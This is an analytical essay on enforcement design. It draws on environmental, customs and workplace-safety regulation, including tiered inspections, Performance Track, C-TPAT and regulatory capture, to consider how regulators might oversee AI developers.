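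The Federal Trade Commission's demands on Anthropic and OpenAI are close to that case, since neither company has a known way to reduce them. The European Commission gives developers a clearer way to reduce its demands, through the Code of Practice or better documentation, but they still have to guess both *s* and *u*.

The size of the burden also matters. Suppose strict scrutiny consisted only of ten information requests a year, costing €3 million in total as in the invented example, and each period were a year. The developer would then accept safety measures costing just over €3.5 million a year to escape it. That could pay for several more safety staff, but perhaps not cover the cost of delaying a product by a week.

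Friction does have one advantage over the fines in Harrington's model. It also burdens firms that comply, which is unfair but gives even a firm that always complies a reason to stay out of the strict group. In the extended model, a firm in the lenient group complies if doing so costs less than about 0.28*s*, although it faces no fine there. The effect is much weaker than in the strict group, because a violator in the lenient group has only a 10 per cent chance of being caught.

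A regulator can strengthen the incentive at little cost by making release from the strict group more certain. Friesen worked out which two-group scheme needs the fewest inspections. The regulator moves firms into the strict group at random, never inspects the lenient group, and releases a firm as soon as it passes an inspection. If an AI regulator selected developers this way, reporting an incident would not affect their chance of selection, so the scheme would not discourage reporting. However, Friesen found that the scheme is impossible to run when compliance is expensive relative to the maximum fine, or when the regulator wants a high rate of compliance.

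Release from more frequent inspections could also depend on more than a clean record. *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* (Coria and Zhang, 2015) proposed also considering whether a firm had adopted cleaner technology. The equivalent for AI might be a specific security measure that an outside expert can check. A developer would then know what step to take, which would be unclear if it were promised fewer questions for "good cooperation".

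### An experiment with students

Real firms may not calculate this way. Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who typically earned about $13 in real money. Each student made 61 choices between complying and violating. The chance of inspection was 20 per cent in the lenient group and 50 per cent in the strict one, with fines of 50 and 300 experimental dollars respectively. The experimenters varied the cost of compliance and the chance that passing an inspection in the strict group would return a student to the lenient one.

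The table gives the share of choices in the strict group that were violations, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| Cost of compliance | 10 per cent chance of release | 90 per cent chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| 200 | 49% (100%) | 37% (0%) |
| 375 | 81% (100%) | 64% (100%) |

The middle row is the main test, because the cost of 200 is more than the expected fine of 150. Under the model, students should comply only if they have a good chance of release. Better odds of release reduced violations, but only from 49 to 37 per cent. Among students who had already played several rounds, violations fell further, from 47 to 29 per cent.

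Cason and Gangadharan attribute the gradual response to ordinary error. People usually choose the better option when it is much better, but make more mistakes when the two options are close. For example, when compliance cost 375 and the chance of release was 90 per cent, the break-even cost under Friesen's formula was about 352, so complying was only a small mistake, and students made it about a third of the time. Risk aversion did not explain the results.

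The experiment supports the idea that people respond to a way out of more frequent inspections, and it suggests that a regulator shouldn't expect conduct to change suddenly at an exact incentive threshold. But it did not test friction without fines, since students in both groups faced fines and the inspections cost them nothing. A company with lawyers and a compliance department might also calculate more carefully than a student with a few dollars at stake.

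### The cost of being a high priority violator

The largest test with real firms concerns air pollution. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state regulators enforced the Clean Air Act. At the time, regulators treated a plant as compliant, as a regular violator, or as a "high priority violator" if its violations were especially serious or frequent.

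One example is a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 a closed valve that should have been open caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another small release in 2012, regulators doubled the fine because of that status. The refinery made two investments in controlling and monitoring pollution, and in 2013 it returned to normal scrutiny.

The data cover 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting industries from 2007 to 2013, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. An earlier version of the paper by Blundell and colleagues gives the average treatment of each kind of plant:

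| Per quarter | Compliant | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine, counting plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |

High priority violators are therefore 1.7 times as likely to be inspected as regular violators, and their average fine is 13 times as high. Some of that difference arises because they commit worse violations. They also invest in pollution control more often, in 17.5 per cent of quarters compared with 4.9 per cent for regular violators, but we can't tell from these raw figures whether the inspections or the fines led them to invest.

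To separate the cost of inspections from the cost of fines, the researchers built a model in which a plant that is out of compliance decides each quarter whether to invest. Investing is expensive but improves the plant's chance of returning to compliance, which would spare it future inspections, fines and high priority status. The researchers then estimated the costs that best explained when real plants had invested. Regulators raise inspections and fines for high priority violators more steeply in some regions and industries than in others, and a steep rise in one doesn't necessarily come with a steep rise in the other. These differences help to separate the two costs.

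Blundell and colleagues estimated that, for the most common of several plant types (44 per cent of plants), an investment was as costly as a $450,000 fine and an inspection as costly as a $37,400 fine. High priority status added the equivalent of $5,600 a quarter. This last figure excludes inspections and fines, so it probably reflects burdens such as deadlines, closer oversight and bad publicity.

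A rough calculation from these figures suggests that friction could matter more than fines for this type of plant. A high priority violator's chance of inspection is about 31 percentage points higher than a compliant plant's, which costs it about $11,600 a quarter. The status itself costs another $5,600, so the extra friction totals about $17,200 a quarter, compared with about $8,000 in extra fines. The investment would take 20 years to pay for itself if it only avoided the cost of the status, about six and a half years if it also avoided the extra inspections, and about four and a half if it avoided the extra fines too.

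These figures are uncertain, however. The calculation applies average inspection rates and fines to one type of plant, and the researchers give no margin of error for the costs of individual types. Two other types, which together make up 30 per cent of plants, seemed to benefit from inspections, perhaps because inspectors helped them find faults. When the researchers assumed that all plants had the same costs, an inspection was equivalent to a fine of only $8,200, which was not statistically significant. High priority status then cost $10,900 a quarter, which was significant. So there is reasonable evidence that the status is a burden, but not that every firm dislikes inspections.

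Fines also create friction. Blundell and colleagues compared their estimate of investment costs with survey data on what plants spend, and concluded that each dollar of fines might cost a plant about $2.40. If so, more than half the burden of a fine comes from things like legal work and damage to the firm's reputation.

High priority violators could also leave that status fairly reliably, but only by fixing every outstanding violation, including minor ones. Of those that had invested in the previous quarter, 49 per cent returned to compliance, 26 per cent became regular violators and 25 per cent remained high priority violators. None left without investing, though this is partly because the researchers counted leaving as a sign that a plant had invested.

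### Pollution without escalating fines

Blundell and colleagues then used their model to estimate what would happen if regulators stopped treating high priority violators more harshly. They simulated equal fines for regular and high priority violators in the same industry and area, without the separate burden of high priority status. Total fines stayed the same.

Without escalation, pollution damage rose by 164 per cent, from about $1.5 million to $4.0 million per plant per quarter. The size of this increase is uncertain, because the $4.0 million estimate has a standard error of about $1.2 million. The share of plants that were high priority violators rose from 1.4 per cent to about 31 per cent. Regulators would have had to impose more than six times as much in fines to keep damage at its original level.

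The simulation that produced the 164 per cent figure changed the fines and removed the cost of high priority violator status, but high priority violators still received more inspections. The figure therefore doesn't measure the benefit of extra scrutiny. The simulation could not change the inspection rule because the data didn't show what violations a different rule would have uncovered. The result is good evidence for saving the harshest treatment for repeat violators when that treatment includes much larger fines. An AI regulator that added only questions and inspections shouldn't expect a similar effect.

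Further escalation can add little. Doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by only about 3 per cent, while total fines rose by 13 per cent. Under the existing system, most plants already had enough reason to avoid becoming high priority violators.

### Scoring the owner as well as the plant

The more recent *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) focuses on inspections instead of fines. It covers Texas's enforcement of water pollution and hazardous waste rules at 7,379 plants between 2012 and 2020. Texas scores each plant on its violations over the past five years, and each owner on all of its plants. A plant with a clean record had a 28 per cent chance of being inspected in a year, compared with 44 per cent for a plant with scores among the worst 1 per cent.

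Most of the violations were failures of management, such as storing toxic waste incorrectly. Firms usually couldn't fix them by buying equipment and had to stay attentive. Many AI safety commitments also require continued attention. For example, after a developer installs a monitoring system, someone has to keep reading the alerts.

When a plant's chance of inspection rose, its violations tended to fall. In a simulation, the average chance of inspection rose by 10 percentage points. Among owners with several plants, the estimated social cost of pollution was 55 per cent lower when the extra inspections were directed at plants with bad records than when they were spread without regard to record, and 76 per cent lower when they were directed by the owner's score. Most of the advantage of using the owner's score came from deterrence, because a violation at one plant could bring inspectors to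 all the owner's other plants.

This study is better evidence than the air pollution study that the choice of whom to inspect matters. An AI regulator could similarly check a developer's other models more closely after a serious failure with one. But Texas also raises penalties for plants with bad scores, and an inspection can uncover violations that lead to fines. The study therefore can't show how much of the deterrence would remain if inspectors could only ask questions.

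### Fines, notices and inspections compared

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, directly compared fines with other measures. They followed 217 large pulp and paper mills regulated by 23 state and federal authorities, using the mills' monthly reports of two common water pollutants. Between 1988 and 1996, the authorities made 2,132 inspections, imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000 for excess discharges, and took 44 formal actions without fines, such as orders to comply and notices of non-compliance.

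In the year after a fine, violations statewide fell by about two-thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because they had learned that their regulator was willing to impose fines. The fine's effect was less than half as large in the second year. The formal actions without a fine had no detectable effect on violations. An additional inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an additional fine, and its effect faded after about a year.

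These results are a strong argument against relying on warnings. The average fine was small for a large mill, yet it affected mills that had not been fined. Similarly, fining one AI developer for ignoring an information request might make every other developer answer more carefully, even if the fined developer could easily afford it.

But a formal notice doesn't create sustained friction the way an information request does. A mill could file the notice away, while an AI developer has to spend staff time answering the request. Inspections are a better comparison, since some involved about 30 days of sampling and checks, and they had at least a modest effect. The data also included only 44 formal actions, so the study could have missed a small effect from them. It controlled for inspections and for lasting differences between states, but it can't completely rule out that regulators imposed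 fines while they were becoming stricter in other ways.

The mills reported their own discharges, so a drop in reported violations could have meant that mills were hiding more of them. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no evidence that they did. Employees responsible for false reports could go to prison, which gave them a strong reason to be truthful.

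### Was there a puzzle to explain?

Harrington's model explains why firms would comply more than the usual theory predicts, so it matters less if they didn't. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, looked for this extra compliance in Norwegian enforcement data and at first seemed to find it. Regulators inspected firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they caught, yet serious violations were fairly rare.

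The puzzle of unexpectedly high compliance largely disappeared when Nyborg and Telle separated minor violations from serious ones. Firms committed many minor violations, which regulators treated leniently, and fewer serious ones, which carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. The ordinary theory of fines predicts this pattern. Nyborg and Telle concluded that unexpectedly high compliance was a hypothesis rather than an established fact, both in Norway and elsewhere.

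A regulator can therefore impose low fines on average and still deter the worst conduct with a severe penalty that it rarely has to use. The same could happen under the EU AI Act. If developers answered the AI Office's questions carefully for several years and the Commission never fined anyone, they might have complied mainly because they risked a large fine or losing access to the European market, rather than because of the questions.

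Raymond (2004), in *Regulatory Compliance with Costly and Uncertain Litigation*, suggested that the cost and uncertainty of going to court could also explain high compliance. If firms bear much of that cost, friction is part of the explanation, since a legal dispute can burden even a firm that wins. The explanation still depends on a regulator willing to take firms to court.

### When the regulator doesn't know the cost of compliance

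Harrington assumed that all firms were identical and that the regulator knew what compliance cost them. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's results don't necessarily hold if firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs.

The worked example shows that the two-group system can also lower compliance. A firm that cycles between the groups has an average inspection chance of about 21 per cent per period. If the regulator instead inspected every firm at that rate and fined each violator it caught 10, the expected fine would be about 2.1. A firm with a compliance cost of 1 would then comply all the time, compared with only 29 per cent of the time in the two-group system. For a firm with a cost of 8, the two-group system would raise compliance from zero to 29 per cent. The regulator therefore can't tell which system is better unless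 it knows roughly how many firms have low costs and how many have high costs.

Blundell and colleagues also found larger benefits from escalation when their model allowed the cost of fixing violations to differ between plants. Plants that can fix a problem cheaply may do so as soon as they become regular violators, while those with higher costs may wait until they face high priority status. The regulator doesn't have to know in advance which plants have higher costs. This works partly because the EPA's system already imposes some fines and extra inspections on regular violators, whereas the lenient group in the worked example faces no penalty for violating.

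An AI regulator would know very little about developers' costs at first, and developers would have good reason to exaggerate them. It would be risky to check only the developers that are not in good standing, because some of the others may comply only while someone is checking. Several levels of scrutiny, with at least some checks and penalties at the lowest one, would be safer than a sharp division between trusted and distrusted developers. The regulator could then see which developers fixed a problem after a first inspection and which waited for tougher enforcement.

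## US programmes that inspect trusted members less

A regulator that promises members fewer inspections has to decide which ones to trust and keep checking whether it was right. Two US agencies have tried this on a large scale. The EPA gave selected factories and other sites a low priority for inspection from 2000 to 2009, and the customs service has offered companies fewer cargo examinations since 2001. Unlike OSHA's national programme, both lasted long enough to show how an agency treats firms after they join.

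### Performance Track

EPA launched the National Environmental Performance Track in 2000 to reward sites that did more for the environment than the law required. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track’s Postmortem*, list four conditions for entry:

- The site needed an environmental management system, meaning organised procedures for meeting environmental rules and improving on them. From 2004 an independent auditor had to check it.
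- It could have no criminal environmental conviction in the past five years and no significant civil violation in the past three.
- It had to show two past improvements and commit to at least four future ones that went beyond the law. Sites with fewer than 50 employees had to show half as many.
- It had to tell its local community about its environmental work and respond to concerns.

Sites chose their own targets, and EPA never defined how ambitious the targets had to be. Officials read a 29-page application but did not visit the site before deciding whether to admit it. They admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants, often after helping them correct their forms, and visited fewer than a third of members over the programme's life.

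In return, EPA gave members publicity, meetings with senior officials and lighter regulation. It made them a low priority for routine inspections, which inspectors carry out without suspecting a particular violation. Members could also file some reports less often and store hazardous waste for longer. In 2004 EPA estimated that its special treatment would save each member about $1,350 a year.

EPA could not fully keep its promise to inspect members less, because states do most of the day-to-day enforcement of US environmental law. By September 2006 only 15 states had agreed to give members low priority for inspections, some with conditions. EPA also judged state agencies partly by how many inspections they made, which gave them a reason to keep inspecting members. Coglianese and Nash studied five member sites closely, and three had recently been inspected.

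Their survey suggests that lighter scrutiny had little to do with who joined. It compared sites that had applied to Performance Track with sites that had not, based on how important they considered various benefits and drawbacks of voluntary programmes. Higher scores mean greater importance.

| | Applicants | Non-applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: exemption from inspections | 3.23 | 3.22 |
| Benefit: recognition as a top performer | 4.19 | 3.58 |
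| Cost: closer government scrutiny | 2.55 | 3.24 |

Both groups valued relief from inspections equally, but applicants cared much more about recognition than the sites that stayed out. In the joining rule, *G* (reputation and legal certainty) mattered more than *S* (the friction avoided). The last row shows a problem for any regulator that offers lighter scrutiny, because the sites that stayed out worried more than applicants that joining would bring closer attention from officials. An AI developer that distrusts its regulator could have the same worry.

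### Were the members any better?

Coglianese and Nash found no evidence that the programme's members generally outperformed similar sites, although EPA called them top performers. They matched five members with five comparable non-members, interviewed managers at all ten, and surveyed 3,346 sites, of which 678 replied. Members' managers often said that joining had been easy because they already did most of what EPA asked. Members stood out for their eagerness to deal with regulators and community groups, which Coglianese and Nash call "extroversion". Managers at the matched sites preferred to comply with the rules and avoid attention.

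The study covered only five pairs, and most of the surveyed sites didn't reply, so it can't rule out a modest difference in performance. The pollution data are mixed too. EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that most of 40 randomly sampled members released smaller amounts of toxic material than the average for their industry. But when consultants weighted releases by the risk to nearby communities, members did slightly worse than average. Members probably performed decently, but EPA couldn't know whether they were exceptional because it never compared applicants with other sites in the same industry.

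The inspector general also found that only two of 30 members had met all their commitments over a three-year term. EPA replied that members had met more than half of their commitments, many of which were deliberately ambitious. That is a reasonable defence of the members, but it doesn't show that Performance Track caused the improvements, since some sites would have made them anyway.

Environmental groups, members of Congress and the press increasingly criticised the programme in its last years. Lisa Jackson had called it "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value" before she became head of EPA in January 2009, and she closed it that May. It had 547 members when it closed, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 700,000 sites with environmental permits. Some EPA staff had questioned spending so much time on benefits for so few members.

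Larger rewards might not have helped it grow. Coglianese and Nash compared EPA's voluntary programmes and found that those with the largest rewards tended to have the fewest members. About 1,300 companies joined the 33/50 Program, which asked only for a letter promising to cut some toxic releases and gave a certificate in return. Only about 50 organisations took part in Project XL, which could exempt them from almost any environmental rule. Intel's Project XL agreement took 100 meetings of four to six hours each.

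Coglianese and Nash attribute this to the political risk for officials. An agency that gives a company a valuable exemption will look foolish if the company turns out not to deserve it, so the agency makes entry harder as the reward grows. In the joining rule, *C* (the cost of joining) therefore rises with *S*, and can rise faster. The comparison doesn't control for other differences between the programmes, but several state programmes with tiered membership have the same pattern. Wisconsin, for example, had 82 members in its easiest tier and six in its most demanding one.

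### C-TPAT and a reward that nobody could confirm

US Customs and Border Protection started the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) in November 2001. Importers, carriers and other companies agree to security measures such as screening their business partners and controlling the seals on containers. In exchange, customs officers are supposed to examine their cargo less often. The programme had almost 11,000 participants by August 2025, and they handled more than half of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

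According to the 2005 GAO report *Cargo Security*, customs officials at first granted benefits to importers before verifying that the promised security measures existed. They based these decisions on what importers reported about themselves and on their past violations. The report also found weaknesses in the verification.

Companies also had trouble verifying that the agency kept its side of the bargain. In 2012 the agency built a data tool called the Dashboard and used it to advertise the benefits of membership. According to the trade magazine The Maritime Executive, top-tier members were supposedly nine times less likely than non-members to have a shipment examined for security, and second-tier members 3.5 times less likely. But GAO analysed the data and found that members' shipments did not consistently have fewer examinations or holds, or shorter processing times.

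Officials then told GAO that they doubted the data's accuracy. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) concluded that the agency could not determine how far members were receiving the benefits, and had probably relied on questionable figures since 2012. But industry officials generally spoke well of C-TPAT, so they may have noticed savings that the data missed, or valued something else about membership.

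The agency had corrected its faulty member records by March 2019, and GAO closed its recommendation. GAO based this decision on the corrected records and procedures, and cited no evidence that the agency was now examining members' cargo less often.

An importer has less reason to join a programme if it doubts the benefit, even if the benefit is real. It can count how often officers open its containers, but not how often they would have opened them if it hadn't joined. If it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the advertised benefit is real, it should count only half of *S* when deciding whether to join. AI developers have the same difficulty with the European Commission's offer of fewer information requests.

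### Incidents without investigations

The 2026 audit looked at what happened when members were involved in smuggling or other security incidents. Customs recorded about 215,000 incidents in the cargo supply chain in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and members were involved in about 2,200 of them, or 1 per cent. That share looks very low, given that members handle half the country's imports.

It is weak evidence that the members were safer, though, because customs learns of most incidents through seizures. If officers examined 9 per cent of non-members' shipments and 1 per cent of members', they would find nine times as many incidents per shipment among non-members even if both groups carried contraband equally often. The two groups may also have carried very different cargo, since express delivery companies accounted for 81 per cent of all incidents. In addition, the agency's central log left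 out incidents that members had reported themselves.

The agency told staff in its guidance to analyse every incident that involved a member. GAO found that they had completed 35 such analyses in five years. Officials said the guidance was out of date and that they did an analysis only when the programme's leaders asked for one.

In one case, officers seized prescription medication from an air carrier in September 2021, and staff recorded, without giving a reason, that they would not analyse the incident. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before the agency suspended it in October 2023. The agency reinstated it in April 2024, and it was involved in another incident the same day. By the end of September 2024, it had been involved in 76 incidents since its reinstatement, and GAO found no sign of further action against it.

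An air carrier can't know what is inside every parcel, so it may not have been to blame for many of these incidents, but the agency was supposed to investigate to find out. According to the agency's records, it suspended or removed 166 members over the five years, but GAO considers that figure unreliable because some entries were duplicates and others were missing.

### How an agency comes to depend on its members

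Regulatory capture can occur without bribes or socialising, because an agency that runs a membership programme needs members to show that the programme works. Coglianese and Nash heard Performance Track's managers speak at many public meetings and thought they "fixated" on increasing membership. OSHA also sought more members for its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempted model workplaces from routine inspections. EPA had based Performance Track on these programs. In 2003 OSHA gave each of its regions a target for new approvals, and membership doubled by 2008.

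The agency also relies on members for information, and their applications tend to look fine until someone checks them on site. EPA seldom found problems with management systems when it read applications, but when it visited 24 members in 2003, it found substandard systems at 15 of them.

Expelling a member then becomes awkward, because the agency has to admit that it chose badly. OSHA expelled only 22 workplaces from its programme in more than 30 years, although GAO found in 2009 that 12 per cent of the sites it checked had an injury or illness rate above their industry's average. The agency also inspects members less, so it finds fewer reasons to expel them. Its statistics improve, which helps it recruit more members.

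EPA kept some checks on members of Performance Track. It asked 82 of them to leave or refused to renew their membership, about one in ten of those it had admitted. It also began to require independent audits after its site visits went badly. But the most common reason for removing a member was a missing annual report, which officials could notice without a site visit.

AI regulators would be more exposed to this than EPA was, because they have few possible members. Few people would notice if EPA lost one of 547 factories, but the White House accord has only six signatories, and the departure of one would be major news. Critics blamed concessions in the EU Code on the European Commission's need for big-name signatures. That need could also make the Commission reluctant to announce that a signatory had broken its commitments.

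Trust can still be useful to a regulator. Coglianese and Nash suggest that sites which enjoy dealing with officials can teach them how an industry works, which could help regulators write better rules. This could be very useful for AI, where officials often learn about the technology from the companies that build it. It is a good reason for regulators to talk often with willing developers, though not to inspect them less.

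### Burdens that favour large firms

Large companies may also favour a burden because their smaller rivals can't afford it. The economist George Stigler argued similarly in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. In the earlier invented example, ten information requests a year cost a developer €3 million. That is 6 per cent of a €50 million turnover, but 0.03 per cent of a €10 billion one.

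The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, offers some evidence of this effect. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers fell 15 per cent for EU users. Sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

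*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found a larger effect on small developers. About a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

Both studies show that a regulatory burden can favour large firms, whether or not anyone intended it to. Neither shows that large firms lobbied for the law to hurt their rivals. The effect may be smaller for frontier AI rules, because their high thresholds exempt most start-ups from the heaviest duties.

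A voluntary regime with lighter scrutiny can add to large firms' advantage, because they find it easier to join. The median applicant to Performance Track had 450 employees, compared with 252 at sites that did not apply, and applicants were less worried about the paperwork. Five organisations, including Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service, accounted for 142 of the final 547 members. A small AI developer could have to choose between the expense of joining and the extra questions it would face if it stayed out. A regulator can ask less of small members, as EPA did, but their models can be as dangerous as those of large companies.

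### Random audits, expulsion rules and outside groups

Random audits would address the problem that the agency inspects members less because it trusts them. If officers open 300 randomly chosen shipments from members and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 100 member shipments has a problem. They couldn't learn this by opening only shipments that looked suspicious.

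A regulator with six developers to supervise can't draw a useful random sample of companies, but it could sample what the companies did. For example, it could ask for the security alerts from ten random days and check how staff had handled each one. Audits reduce the reward for joining, however. If OSHA had planned to inspect half of its members instead of at most 30 per cent, *S* would have been noticeably smaller. Audits also help only if the agency acts on them, and the customs service already knew about the air carrier's incidents.

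Published expulsion rules could make inaction harder to hide. GAO recommended that the customs service adopt clear, documented criteria for acting against members involved in incidents, and the service's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, agreed. Such rules work best for failures that are easy to see. A rule that expelled an AI developer after, say, three serious incidents would give it a reason not to report the third. Expelling developers for hiding an incident or failing to fix its cause would be better, although officials would need to use more judgement and members would have more to dispute.

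In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a formal role in regulation, a system they call tripartism. A group would see all the information that the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to sue. It would therefore be able to see if the regulator had become too lenient. Because firms might capture the group too, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for its place.

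Performance Track gives some support to this idea. In 2005 EPA proposed more benefits for members. A lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that these would weaken oversight of sites that hadn't earned lighter scrutiny, and about 30 other organisations backed him. EPA adopted only modest changes. These groups had no formal role, but they could use public data on toxic releases and violations to show that some members had poor records.

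Outsiders have much less public data on AI developers. Giving an outside group full access to a developer's security plans would increase the risk of leaks, and few groups have the staff to assess a model evaluation. Those that do may depend on the industry for funding or future jobs. A regulator could let a few vetted experts see the sensitive material and give everyone else a summary, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's choice of experts.

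### When firms can opt out

*Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) shows that a reward for complying and a penalty for violating are not equivalent incentives when firms can stay out altogether and the regulator sometimes makes mistakes. Economists usually treat the two as equivalent, because a firm that would lose €1 million by breaking a rule has the same reason to comply as one that would gain €1 million by following it.

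In the example, the regulator inspects every participant but is wrong a quarter of the time, so a violator has a 75 per cent chance of a penalty and a compliant firm has a 25 per cent chance. The cost of complying is spread evenly across firms from 0 to 1. Some firms gain 1.5 from taking part and others gain 0.5, while a firm that stays out neither gains nor loses anything. Each firm does whatever leaves it best off.

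Suppose 20 firms out of 100 have the high benefit and 80 the low one. The example then gives these results:

| Incentive | Comply | Violate | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Penalty of 2 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Reward of 1, no penalty | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If every firm had to take part, 50 would comply under either a penalty of 1 or a reward of 1. Once firms can leave, doubling the penalty removes the violators but also cuts the number of firms that comply from 30 to 20. The low-benefit firms that were complying leave because a mistaken penalty would now be too large a loss for them. Compliance falls this way whenever fewer than a third of firms have the high benefit.

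With the reward, every firm joins, including 40 low-benefit firms that violate the rules. They join partly because the regulator may reward them by mistake. An agency that grants benefits based on an application, as the customs service did, should expect to attract some firms like these.

The result depends on the regulator making mistakes. If it always judged compliance correctly, a firm that complied would never pay a penalty, so a tougher penalty would not drive it away. Vague commitments and overworked inspectors make mistakes more likely, so an AI regulator should improve its ability to check compliance before it raises penalties for members.

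In Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov's model, staying out means giving up the regulated activity, as when a landlord stops renting out homes. Leaving a voluntary AI regime is usually easier because the developer can keep releasing models. How much easier depends on which rules still apply. A developer that leaves the EU Code is still subject to the AI Act, while the White House accord has no corresponding law.

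Friction can make leaving less attractive. Suppose staying out of the regime in the example lowers a firm's payoff by 0.5 through extra questions and delay, which the original model does not assume. With a penalty of 1, all 100 firms now join, but 50 of them violate, because low-benefit firms lose less by breaking the rules inside than by facing the friction outside. With a penalty of 2, 60 firms join and comply, while the other 40 stay out and accept the friction.
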